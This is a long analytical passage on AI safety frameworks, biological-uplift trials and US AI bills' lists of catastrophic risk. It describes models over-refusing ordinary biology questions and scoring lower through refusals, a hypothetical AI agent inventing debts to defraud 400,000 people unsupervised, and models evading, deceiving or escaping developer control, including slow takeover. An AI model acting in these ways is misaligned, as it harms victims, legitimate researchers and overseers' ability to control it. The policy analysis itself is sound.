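Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The scores depend on judgement and measure what a company has written, not what it does. A badly designed process can score as well as a good one. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version that took effect that May.

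Nine of the twelve companies monitored between two and four areas of risk, usually chosen from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Few explained why they had left others out. Nine companies scored zero for committing to look for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Meta did better on a related criterion, because it planned regular exercises to identify new threats and allowed for adding "entirely new risk domains". The lists could in principle be extended, but hardly any company had promised to do the work required.

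Cohere, which makes language models for businesses, gave the clearest reason for an exclusion. It left out self-copying and autonomy, as well as radiological and nuclear risks, because it found studies of them "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". That description is fair, but it is a reason to doubt any estimate of the danger, including a low one, and Cohere used it to leave the danger out. Under that rule, a risk is listed only after others have studied it well.

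Safeguards were less developed than thresholds. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do. This differs from misuse, where companies already know how to train models to refuse requests and watch for suspicious customers. A company can name loss of control in its policy but have few options besides stopping when a model crosses the threshold.

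Pausing was central to Anthropic's first policy, but Version 3, in February 2026, removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues, whose scores predate the change, credit Anthropic with publishing extensive reasons for it, which DeepMind had not done for its weaker wording. The change matters more for the general concern about catastrophe than for the example of a novice with a chatbot. Because a company that pauses doesn't create the more capable model, a pause works against any route to catastrophe, including those nobody has listed.

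The main argument against a unilateral pause is that it may only hand the lead to a less careful developer. METR's original proposal allowed for this with a conditional escape clause. As Painter describes it, a company that continued because others were already creating intolerable risks would have to notify the authorities, call for government intervention, and tell its staff and the public that the danger was no longer hypothetical.

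## 2024 to 2026: the tests built to check the biological threshold

Every company that listed biological weapons in its policy then had to find out whether its models could help someone make one. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would give the model to half of a group of would-be attackers and compare how many in each half succeed. Testers therefore use substitutes, and their results depend heavily on which substitute they choose.

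### From the threshold to a test

The closest lawful substitute is a trial in which beginners do real laboratory work on something harmless. The most demanding version would give each participant some money, a simple workspace and several months to make a harmless virus from start to finish, and would also give half of them an AI mentor. This would still leave out the extra difficulty of working with a dangerous organism and everything an attacker has to do after making it. The trials researchers have run leave out even more, because they supply the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks.

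Testers can instead ask people to write an attack plan and have experts score it. A plan can cover stages that no laboratory could safely test, such as obtaining materials. But nobody finds out whether the plan works, so the score is an expert's guess at what would happen if somebody with little practical experience tried to carry it out.

The cheapest tests are sets of questions with known answers, which a company can run on every new model without recruiting participants. They don't measure whether a user would know what to ask, notice a wrong answer, or be able to physically carry out what the answer describes.

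All these substitutes are easier than the real task, which is why Karnofsky had wanted tests as hard as anyone could run. Poor scores on question sets were enough to place models below the threshold, but once models scored well, companies needed harder and slower tests to determine whether the models had reached it.

### Early trials of written plans

RAND's experiment of January 2024, which Dean Ball had cited against Biden's order, compared plans written with and without a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a 2026 Amazon paper by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, reports that the experiment involved only 15 teams and that the p-value for the difference between the two sets of plans was 0.64. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time.

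OpenAI published a larger study the same month, with 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Those who had GPT-4 as well as the internet gave slightly more accurate answers. On a ten-point scale, the biologists gained 0.88 points and the students 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI treated a score of 8 as concerning but acknowledged that the number was fairly arbitrary.

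Neither study showed that the models were useless. Fifteen teams can reveal only a very large effect, and both groups tested models from 2023.

Companies still run small trials of this kind. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which beginners had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Some used Reflection's model Beam and others used Kimi K3, another company's model, with no other resources. Reflection acknowledged that the sample was small, that one outlier distorted it and that the difference between the groups was not significant. It then concluded that neither model offers beginners material help. The trial can't support that conclusion, because nobody worked without a model. At most it could show whether Beam adds to the risk from a model people can already get.

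### The laboratory trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) moved the comparison into a laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. A harmless virus stood in for a dangerous one. Participants were given goals but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum, one of the funders, was consulted on the design but had no authority over it.

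The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), against five of 76 without it (6.6%). By the ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues use, U was 0.79, which taken alone would mean that AI made people slightly less likely to succeed. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut a beginner's chance of success to about a quarter of what it was without AI, or more than doubled it.

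The interval is so wide because the work was much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Only nine of the 153 participants succeeded, which left the trial with about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures favoured AI a little more. On 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked, a larger share of the AI group succeeded. In growing cells, a core task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result,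 but it fits a modest benefit better than none.

The models often gave wrong answers about genetic sequences, and beginners couldn't tell. The group with AI and the group without it both rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, the group with AI came to see it as less helpful, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The trial's participants had an easier task than a real attacker, because they didn't have to find a laboratory or materials, or join the steps into one process. But an attacker could have more than the four hours of training the participants received in using the models, and could use newer models. Hong and colleagues warned readers not to treat the result as an estimate of the worst case.

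### A larger effect at the computer

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) reported a far larger effect on work done entirely at a computer. The study had 57 beginners work on eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had backgrounds such as philosophy and English and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had programming skills, and most of them did one longer task each, under one condition. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Biologists had also attempted four of the sets, using the internet and with 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the beginners with AI beat them on three.

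But the models often scored higher alone than the beginners did with their help. Beginners would often have done better by copying the models' answers, so the study may measure what the models know more than what a beginner can do with that knowledge. Some participants also had experience testing language models, which would have helped them get good answers. Even so, 89.6% reported little difficulty in getting information that could be misused, despite the companies' safeguards.

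*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, infers that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The figures of 4.16 and 1.4 measure different things, so their ratio means little. But the contrast between digital and physical work makes the thresholds harder to apply, because they refer to making a weapon, which is physical, while most of the tests that companies can afford to repeat are digital.

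### Safeguards without a clear crossing

Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide on their safeguards before either of these studies was published. Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, reports safety tests that included question sets, expert probing and a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. In that trial, the people with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group. Anthropic had treated a fivefold increase as the threshold for significant risk, but the control group scored 25%, so reaching the threshold would have required a score of 125%. If the maximum score was 100%, no model could have reached it. A company that sets a ratio in advance has to guess how well people will do without help, and a wrong guess can make the threshold impossible to reach.

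Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. The safeguards included classifiers (separate programs that scan conversations and block dangerous ones) and tighter security against theft of the model's parameters. In July OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as "High" in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a beginner cause severe biological harm.

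The companies had written thresholds based on what a model could do, but they acted when they couldn't show that it lacked the ability. This was sensible, because an unnecessary filter inconveniences some biologists, while a missing one could contribute to a mass killing. It also made the thresholds less automatic. When tests can't remove the doubt, the company has to judge how much doubt is too much, and a company under more commercial pressure might judge differently.

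Hong and colleagues later provided a rare check, because their participants could use Opus 4, among other models, with its filters off. Their result leaves the question open because the interval includes both no help and a more than doubled chance of success.

### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of its policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential and use them.

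Anthropic judged in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, because its specific advice could save even experts substantial time. This evidence doesn't quite match the threshold, which concerns non-experts. An expert can recognise a good answer and discard a bad one, which Hong's beginners often could not do. *Section 2*, from the same set of summaries, notes that Mythos Preview also saturated many of the tests, scoring too high for them to measure further improvement. Under the policy version it adopted that February, Anthropic relies less on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk.

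Later models have stayed between the two thresholds. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as CB-1 in June but said the CB-2 decision was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but decided the model fell short of CB-2. It gave Opus 5 the same classification in July. In September it concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed to design and use a new weapon, and it released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same biological protections as Opus 5.

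The wording of CB-2 had changed in the meantime. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas' database of changes to companies' terms, compares the two versions. The earlier one covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with experts. The new one requires a model to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic described the change as a clarification, although a heading in its *Risk Report* (2026) refers to an "updated threshold". Under the earlier wording, it would have been harder to argue that a model giving significant help to well-resourced attackers had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic protected the model anyway, so the rewording doesn't seem to have removed a safeguard, but it did make the threshold harder to reach just as models were approaching it.

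OpenAI's models are in a similar position. The company released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, on 30 October 2026 and rated it High but not Critical. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the model exceeded the High line in three of four tests. A month later, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reported that OpenAI's newest flagship showed mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability.

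### What a specific danger made possible

SecureBio also found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with OpenAI's outer layer of filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading the checks on DNA orders. Earlier models had usually refused these requests. After SecureBio reported this, and before the November release, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request. Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the public would probably have been protected anyway, but a company that relies on several layers needs to know when one is missing. Testers could look for this gap only because someone had specified what the model should refuse.

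A specific promise also lets outsiders see when a company breaks it. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's biological classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. Anthropic itself disclosed the gap in its August risk report and lowered the verdict it had given in February. The episode is evidence that activating ASL-3 did not mean the safeguards covered every use. But no one could have identified the same gap as a failure if the company had promised only to be careful.

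The attention to biology may also have stopped some real misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. That wording is far from showing that they wanted a weapon. As in this case, the people of concern may be trained scientists, whereas CB-1 and most of the trials are about beginners.

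Governments have found the danger concrete enough to fund work on it. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes a new AI Biosecurity Lab in the United Kingdom, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million committed by OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will support medical research and work to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

### Outgrown tests and blocked biologists

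Question sets quickly lost their usefulness. Zhang and colleagues cite a test of practical virology on which the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Once models pass such a test, a higher score is little evidence that they are more dangerous. People who agree about the score can still disagree about what it means, because they can cite either the question sets, on which beginners beat biologists, or the laboratory work, where the result was 5.2% against 6.6%.

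The safeguards also interfere with the tests. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI changed only what it will answer and who may use it. On one test of hazardous biological knowledge, Rosalind refused 9.4% of the questions and got 78.3% right, while Astra refused 29.2% and got 63.3% right. Because the models share the same parameters, the 15-point gap comes from the difference in refusals. OpenAI allows for this by also calculating a score that counts every refusal as correct. Rosalind's was 85.0%, above the 80% that OpenAI uses as an indication of High ability. Without such a correction, a company could make a model appear less capable by training it to refuse more.

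Refusals also hinder biologists. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biological questions led Anthropic's system to pass users to a weaker model. Fable is the general-use version of Anthropic's most capable model, and Mythos is the same model with fewer restrictions. In November, Anthropic reported about 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. But according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and sends them to Opus 5. Biologists therefore usually get a less capable assistant rather than a flat refusal, though Opus 5 has its own biological protections. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports that Dario Amodei answered a critic with a list of company decisions that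 included its aggressive biological filtering, and Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions cost the company a good deal.

Both companies now ask biologists to prove who they are. Anthropic has a verification programme for life scientists, and OpenAI gives Rosalind only to organisations that show a legitimate purpose and control who uses it. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI announced trusted access for vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence. This is better than refusing everyone, because it lets the people who make vaccines use the strongest models. But independent researchers may find the requirements hard to meet, and vetting wouldn't stop a dangerous person with genuine credentials.

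*BioTIER* (2026), a refusal benchmark that SecureBio also used on GPT-6.2 Astra, is meant to make refusals more targeted. If such benchmarks work, some of the burden on legitimate biology came from crude filters rather than from the threshold itself.

### Proposals for better tests

One proposal would keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them. The reason is that a tester needs evidence about nearly the whole process of developing a new weapon to show that a model has crossed CB-2, but a company needs to find only one step the model can't do to deny it. Companies therefore tend to conclude that a model hasn't crossed the threshold, even when they are acting in good faith. A warning level would depend on something a trial can measure, such as how much time a model saves on one step or how often a person has to correct it. The company would commit in advance to the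 result that triggers more protection.

This would use evidence like the 21 of 22 steps in Hong's trial, which counted for little when the measure was complete success. It would also require many more numbers like Anthropic's fivefold increase, and somebody could set any of them badly. It would reduce the company's discretion only if outsiders could see the levels and the results.

Others want harder tests, especially a long trial in which beginners go through the whole process with a harmless virus on a limited budget. Its advocates also want agreement beforehand on what success rate would justify costly action, so that nobody can dismiss the result afterwards. But such trials are slow. Hong's trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared the following February, when newer models were available. Anthropic released at least five more advanced models between May and November 2026. A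 trial that takes most of a year can correct general estimates of how much AI helps beginners, but its results come too late to inform the decision to release a particular model.

In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues at Amazon tried to set rules for trials of written plans. Their threshold-exceedance method specifies in advance who counts as a non-expert, which stages of an attack the plan must cover, and how large an improvement must be to count. Some participants write a plan with the model from the start, while others write one alone and revise it with the model the next day. The model provides material uplift if, on the same measure, both comparisons show a statistically significant difference of at least 10% of the scale. That is about one point on a ten-point scale, so the biologists' gain of 0.88 in OpenAI's 2024 study would have fallen just short even if it had been significant.

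Amazon applied the method to an unnamed model before its release. The study had 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, and four to six experts scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. Uplift was smallest in biology, where the experts put the average chance that an aided plan would cause mass casualties at 2.6%. Only the radiological plans met the full standard for material uplift. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, repeated the tests, and reported that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

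This result raises doubts about the existing lists that leave out radiological weapons. OpenAI had moved them off its main list in April 2025, and Cohere had left them out because the studies were too immature. One unnamed model is not enough to show that the companies were wrong, and the scenarios aimed at 100 casualties, far below the catastrophes most company policies describe. But the result does show that a company can't assume a model that is weak in biology is also weak elsewhere, even among the four types of weapon that policymakers usually group together.

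The method still requires judgement. Requiring both comparisons to show uplift guards against false alarms, but it would clear a model that was very good at helping beginners start but no use for revision. One supporting criterion, expert-level instruction, was so easy that the model passed it in all four domains, so it couldn't distinguish between them. The experts also scored plans that nobody had tried to carry out.

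OpenAI's newer tests instead measure what a model can discover or do by itself. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three. In one, the model predicts which hypotheses unpublished experiments will support. In another, run by the company Sequitur Research, it carries out as much of a simulated laboratory process as it can without help, using harmless organisms. In the third, EUREKA-Bench, the model must invent new methods in computational biology and is graded on their originality. OpenAI says it uses this test because open-ended scientific creativity could lead to dangerous lines of research that are "hard to anticipate".

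That reasoning is close to the general capability concern, though OpenAI reached it through biology. A test of how well a model invents methods isn't tied to any particular weapon, and a test of how much laboratory work it can do alone is relevant to an AI attacker as well as a human one. But both test biological research, so they would miss a model whose main strength was deception.

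## 2024 to 2026: the examples become closed lists in law

Companies set the biological thresholds that these tests check, and a company can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did with CB-2. A statute is harder to change. Legislators began writing similar lists of dangers into bills in early 2024, a few months after Biden signed his order, and over the next two years the lists lost the order's open wording.

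### How the catch-all disappeared

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The lobbying affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the one-sentence statement on extinction, co-sponsored it. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The final text defined this as "any of the following" four kinds of harm: mass casualties from a CBRN weapon, severe damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, severe damage from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, and other grave harms of comparable severity.

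The last of these kept the list open, much as the words "such as by" had in Biden's order. A danger nobody had thought of would count if it was as severe as the others.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, not because its list was too open. He argued that this limit could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Urbina's program, which ran on a 2015 Mac, is a good example of such a model.

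Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and all frontier developers to report on new models and serious incidents, but it doesn't forbid any releases. Its definition of catastrophic risk, which Counsel Stack reprints as codified, applies only if a model threatens to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also arise from "a single incident involving a frontier model doing any of the following", and the list that follows has three items and no catch-all.

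Wiener's second bill closed the list by leaving out the last item in SB 1047's list. Both bills used the phrase "any of the following", so that phrase didn't close the list.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a shorter list of its own. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and the amended text closely follows California's SB 53. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the bill was modeled on the California act and passed the Illinois House unanimously.

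The federal version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), keeps the floor, the single-incident requirement and the phrase "any of the following". In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating among members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft would require outside evaluators to alert the Commerce Department to any "imminent enumerated risk". The word "enumerated" reflects how, in three years, the dangers had gone from being examples of a wider category to being the whole of it.

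### The texts side by side

The table gives the content of each definition. SB 1047 and SB 53 are California bills.

| Text | Weapons | Cyberattacks | AI acting alone or out of control | Floor | Single incident? | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | CBRN | Attacks on critical infrastructure, by the model or with its precise instructions | Conduct with limited human oversight that would be a crime | Mass casualties; for the cyber and crime items, $500 million would also do | No | Open, for harms of comparable severity |
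| SB 53 (2025) | CBRN, with expert-level help | Only attacks by a model with no meaningful human oversight | Murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful oversight; evading its developer or user | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | Yes | Closed |
| RAISE Act, as first passed (June 2025) | CBRN | No separate item | Conduct with no meaningful human intervention that would be a crime | 100 dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion | No | Closed |
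| RAISE Act, as amended (2026) | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | Closed |
| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | Presumably, as in SB 53 | Closed |
| FRONTIER Act (introduced July 2026) | CBRN, with help that is not publicly available | Help with a cyber weapon, or attacks by a model with no meaningful oversight | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | Yes | Closed |
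| Anthropic's draft (reported October 2026) | Biological | Cyberattack | Escaping its developer's control | As SB 53, and the risk must be imminent | Not reported | Closed |

A model can pose a catastrophic risk before anyone has died, as long as an event at least as large as the floor is foreseeable.

Mondaq's summary of the Illinois act treats the harm threshold and the listed examples as alternatives, so that a model that evaded control would pose a catastrophic risk even if it threatened no one. That would make the law much broader than California's. This is probably a paraphrasing error, since Illinois started from a text that requires both conditions.

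SB 53 lists a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who directs a model, step by step, to shut down a large city's hospitals provides that oversight himself, so his attack isn't covered. The FRONTIER Act fills this gap by adding cyber weapons to its weapons item.

The FRONTIER Act may have opened a loophole. SB 53 excludes information that people can already get in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer can't defend its model by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answers. The FRONTIER Act repeats that exclusion, but its weapons item covers only help "that is not publicly available". If a court read that phrase literally, help from a rival's public chatbot would count as publicly available, and every developer could defend itself by citing the others. Reflection used similar reasoning when it compared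 its model Beam with another company's and drew a reassuring conclusion.

Anthropic's draft appears to have the shortest list. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, lists three sources of risk that could justify blocking a model: a bioweapon, a model escaping its developer's control and a cyberattack. If that list is exact, the government couldn't block a model for giving excellent help with a radiological weapon. In Amazon's study that July, radiological plans were the only ones that met the full standard for material uplift. But journalists may have shortened "chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear" to "bioweapon", and Anthropic's own policy covers chemical weapons.

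### How much the loss-of-control clause covers

The third item in SB 53 is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and the FRONTIER Act has nearly the same words. The item does not specify a method. It would cover a model that escaped its developer's control and then killed thousands of people, whether the model used a virus, Yudkowsky's diamond bacteria or something nobody has imagined. So a closed list can include an item that covers any method, and the law keeps almost all of the general concern about an AI that acts against its makers' wishes.

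American negligence law often requires only that someone could have foreseen the general kind of harm. A court could follow the same approach and find a risk "foreseeable" under the definition even if nobody had imagined how the harm would happen, though a developer might argue that the specific route must be foreseeable too.

However, the clause leaves out several kinds of catastrophe. It doesn't cover misuse by an unlisted route, such as using a model to plan the derailment of a crowded train, because the person controls the model throughout and a train isn't a listed weapon. It also doesn't cover a disastrous mistake by an AI that manages an electricity grid and is trying to do what its operators want, because the AI hasn't evaded anyone's control and an honest mistake isn't murder or theft.

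Slow takeovers are the hardest case. In Karnofsky's 2022 argument, millions of coordinated AI systems earn money, rent computers and recruit allies for a long time before they use force. A regulator could argue that a mass killing was already foreseeable at that stage. The companies would answer that each step was small and mostly legal, and under the law the regulator would have to prove that those steps would lead to a single, enormous incident.

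### A billion dollars in small frauds

In a hypothetical case, a company's AI agent collects overdue payments. It finds that it collects more by inventing debts, and over a year it defrauds 400,000 people of $3,000 each, a total of $1.2 billion. No one at the company supervises the calls or notices the fraud.

The case meets most of SB 53's conditions. The loss exceeds $1 billion, money counts as property, and the agent acted without meaningful oversight. Its conduct would be theft if a person had done it, and the law explicitly includes "theft by false pretense". The case fails because no single incident caused the loss. The largest incident is one fraud of $3,000, and counting each day's frauds as one incident gives about $3.3 million, a third of one percent of the $1 billion threshold.

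The FRONTIER Act excludes the case for the same reason, and the laws of Illinois and New York presumably do too. Anthropic's draft would probably also exclude it on other grounds, because inventing a debt over the telephone involves neither a bioweapon nor a cyberattack.

Both earlier texts would have covered this case. SB 1047 had a lower floor, $500 million, and its clause on autonomous crime had no single-incident condition. The RAISE Act as first passed set its floor at $1 billion but also let the damage accumulate. The later definition covers less because of its single-incident condition, not because its list is closed, since theft is on that list.

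Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act defines an incident, so a company's lawyers and a regulator's could still argue over what counts as one. The regulator would call the year of frauds a single scheme. There would be little to argue about if the agent had drained all 400,000 accounts in one afternoon. Insurers regularly argue over whether losses came from one event or several. After the attacks on the World Trade Center in 2001, American juries decided that the two towers were one insured event under some policies and two under others.

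The single-incident condition is reasonable because, without it, every successful product would eventually count as a catastrophe. If a model had 100 million users and each lost $10 a year to its errors or to petty misuse, the total would be $1 billion. But the first version of SB 1047 had a less strict rule for cyberattacks, which counted either a single incident or multiple related ones. That wording would cover the fraudulent agent and still exclude millions of unconnected losses.

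Other laws would still apply to the frauds. Americans reported losing more than $12 billion to fraud in 2024, and agencies and courts handle such cases every day. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act, from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, confirms that the bill would leave generally applicable laws in place. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, argued that states should handle fraud while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That division is sensible for fraud by people, but it works less well here because fraud law usually requires an intent to deceive, and in this case the deception comes only from the software. Victims could sue the company for negligence, but no rule would have required anyone to look for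 the behaviour beforehand.

### Duties that don't wait for deaths

Companies must plan for risks that meet the definition of catastrophic risk. They must report events that meet a separate definition, of a "critical safety incident", which varies more between the texts.

Under SB 53, a company must report unauthorised access to a model's weights (its parameters), or loss of control of a model, only if it results in death or bodily injury. The company must also report a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. If a model copied itself to a server abroad without deceiving its developer or injuring anyone, the company would not have to report it in California.

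The FRONTIER Act drops both injury conditions. Companies would have to report any theft of the weights and any loss of control within 72 hours, even if there were no deaths, damage or listed weapon. This is the closest the American texts come to a rule about the general concern, because a regulator would learn that a system had escaped before anyone knew what it might do. The case of the fraudulent agent might be reportable if the agent had concealed its methods from the company, but the losses themselves would never be.

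The bill doesn't define loss of control, and specialists haven't agreed on a definition either. If the term were read loosely, it would cover a chatbot that ignores an instruction, and officials would receive more reports than they could handle. A strict reading could let a company avoid reporting an escaped model that it shut down within the hour. The official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could ask for more detail in each report, but the bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to define the term.

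Emergency orders have a higher bar. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". Nobody would need to have died, but the risk would have to be on the list, be of the required size and come from a single incident. According to Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, the company could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and the courts could review it. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

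Such an order could stop training as well as release, so it would also protect against unlisted routes, as a company's own pause would. The list limits only the reasons for which the Secretary may issue the order.

The definition of an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk" might weaken the requirement of imminence, because a risk can be present long before the harm it threatens. Read literally, the definition would allow an order against any model that poses a catastrophic risk today, even if the harm were years away. A judge would probably resist that reading, because it makes the word "imminent" pointless.

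Under Anthropic's draft, only the Commerce Department could have a model suspended, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Stanciuc reports that safety advocates were furious. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Shakeel Hashim objected in Transformer that it made models much harder to block than the FRONTIER Act would and set no standards for the evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was milder, writing on X that the proposal was "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. As reported, none of these critics objected to the draft's enumerated list of dangers. They cared more about who could act on a danger and how fast.

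### Arguments for closing the list

The best argument for a closed list is that companies should be able to work out from the text whether they are breaking the law, especially when they may owe $1 million a day. American courts can strike down penal laws that are too vague for people to follow. With a closed list, auditors also know what to examine. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside body to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. That is already a difficult judgement, and auditors would be unlikely to agree if the set of risks were unlimited.

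Fair notice to companies doesn't explain the history very well, though. SB 1047, which could have blocked a release, had an open list, while SB 53, which mainly requires publication and reporting, has a closed one. Vagueness does less harm in a law like SB 53, so legislators guided by fairness to companies would have done the reverse. More likely, Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign, and shortened or softened whatever opponents had attacked.

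The argument from official discretion is stronger, especially for emergency powers. A minister who can halt any model that seems dangerous can also halt the model of a company the president dislikes. CNA reports that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, and that Washington forced the company in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government did this using export controls, which were designed for something else. That experience gives Anthropic an understandable reason, besides the obvious commercial one, to want a short list and a judge. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had a similar worry, and their emergency section would be the only way any federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

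A closed list covers only the dangers its drafters foresaw, however, and this one would be difficult to update. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the compute and revenue thresholds by regulation, which would exempt some developers, but not lower them or add a danger to the list. If a new kind of catastrophe became likely, Congress would have to pass another act, and CNA's report notes that it has not yet passed any such law.

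The list would also affect what auditors may conclude. Because their standard weighs a model's benefits against the listed catastrophic risks, a model with serious unlisted dangers could pass with a good report. Auditors could mention those dangers, but no duty or penalty depends on them.

American drug law combines notice with flexibility. It lists banned substances by name, so people can look up what is forbidden, but the government can temporarily add a dangerous new drug without waiting for Congress. An AI statute could similarly let the Under Secretary add a danger for a year or two, with published reasons and court review. None of the American texts has such a provision. A statute could also use broader lists for mild consequences and narrower lists for severe ones. A vague trigger is tolerable for a report, which burdens a company little, but a shutdown order needs a precise one. The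 FRONTIER Act does this in part, since its incident reports are broader than its emergency orders.

The lists also affect companies beyond their legal reach. Mondaq reports that on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI published a voluntary governance framework designed to align with the three states' laws. The states had taken their lists from a debate in which company policies were already prominent, and OpenAI was now adapting its own policy to the resulting laws. Each list makes the others look more authoritative, although nobody has added evidence that any of them is complete.

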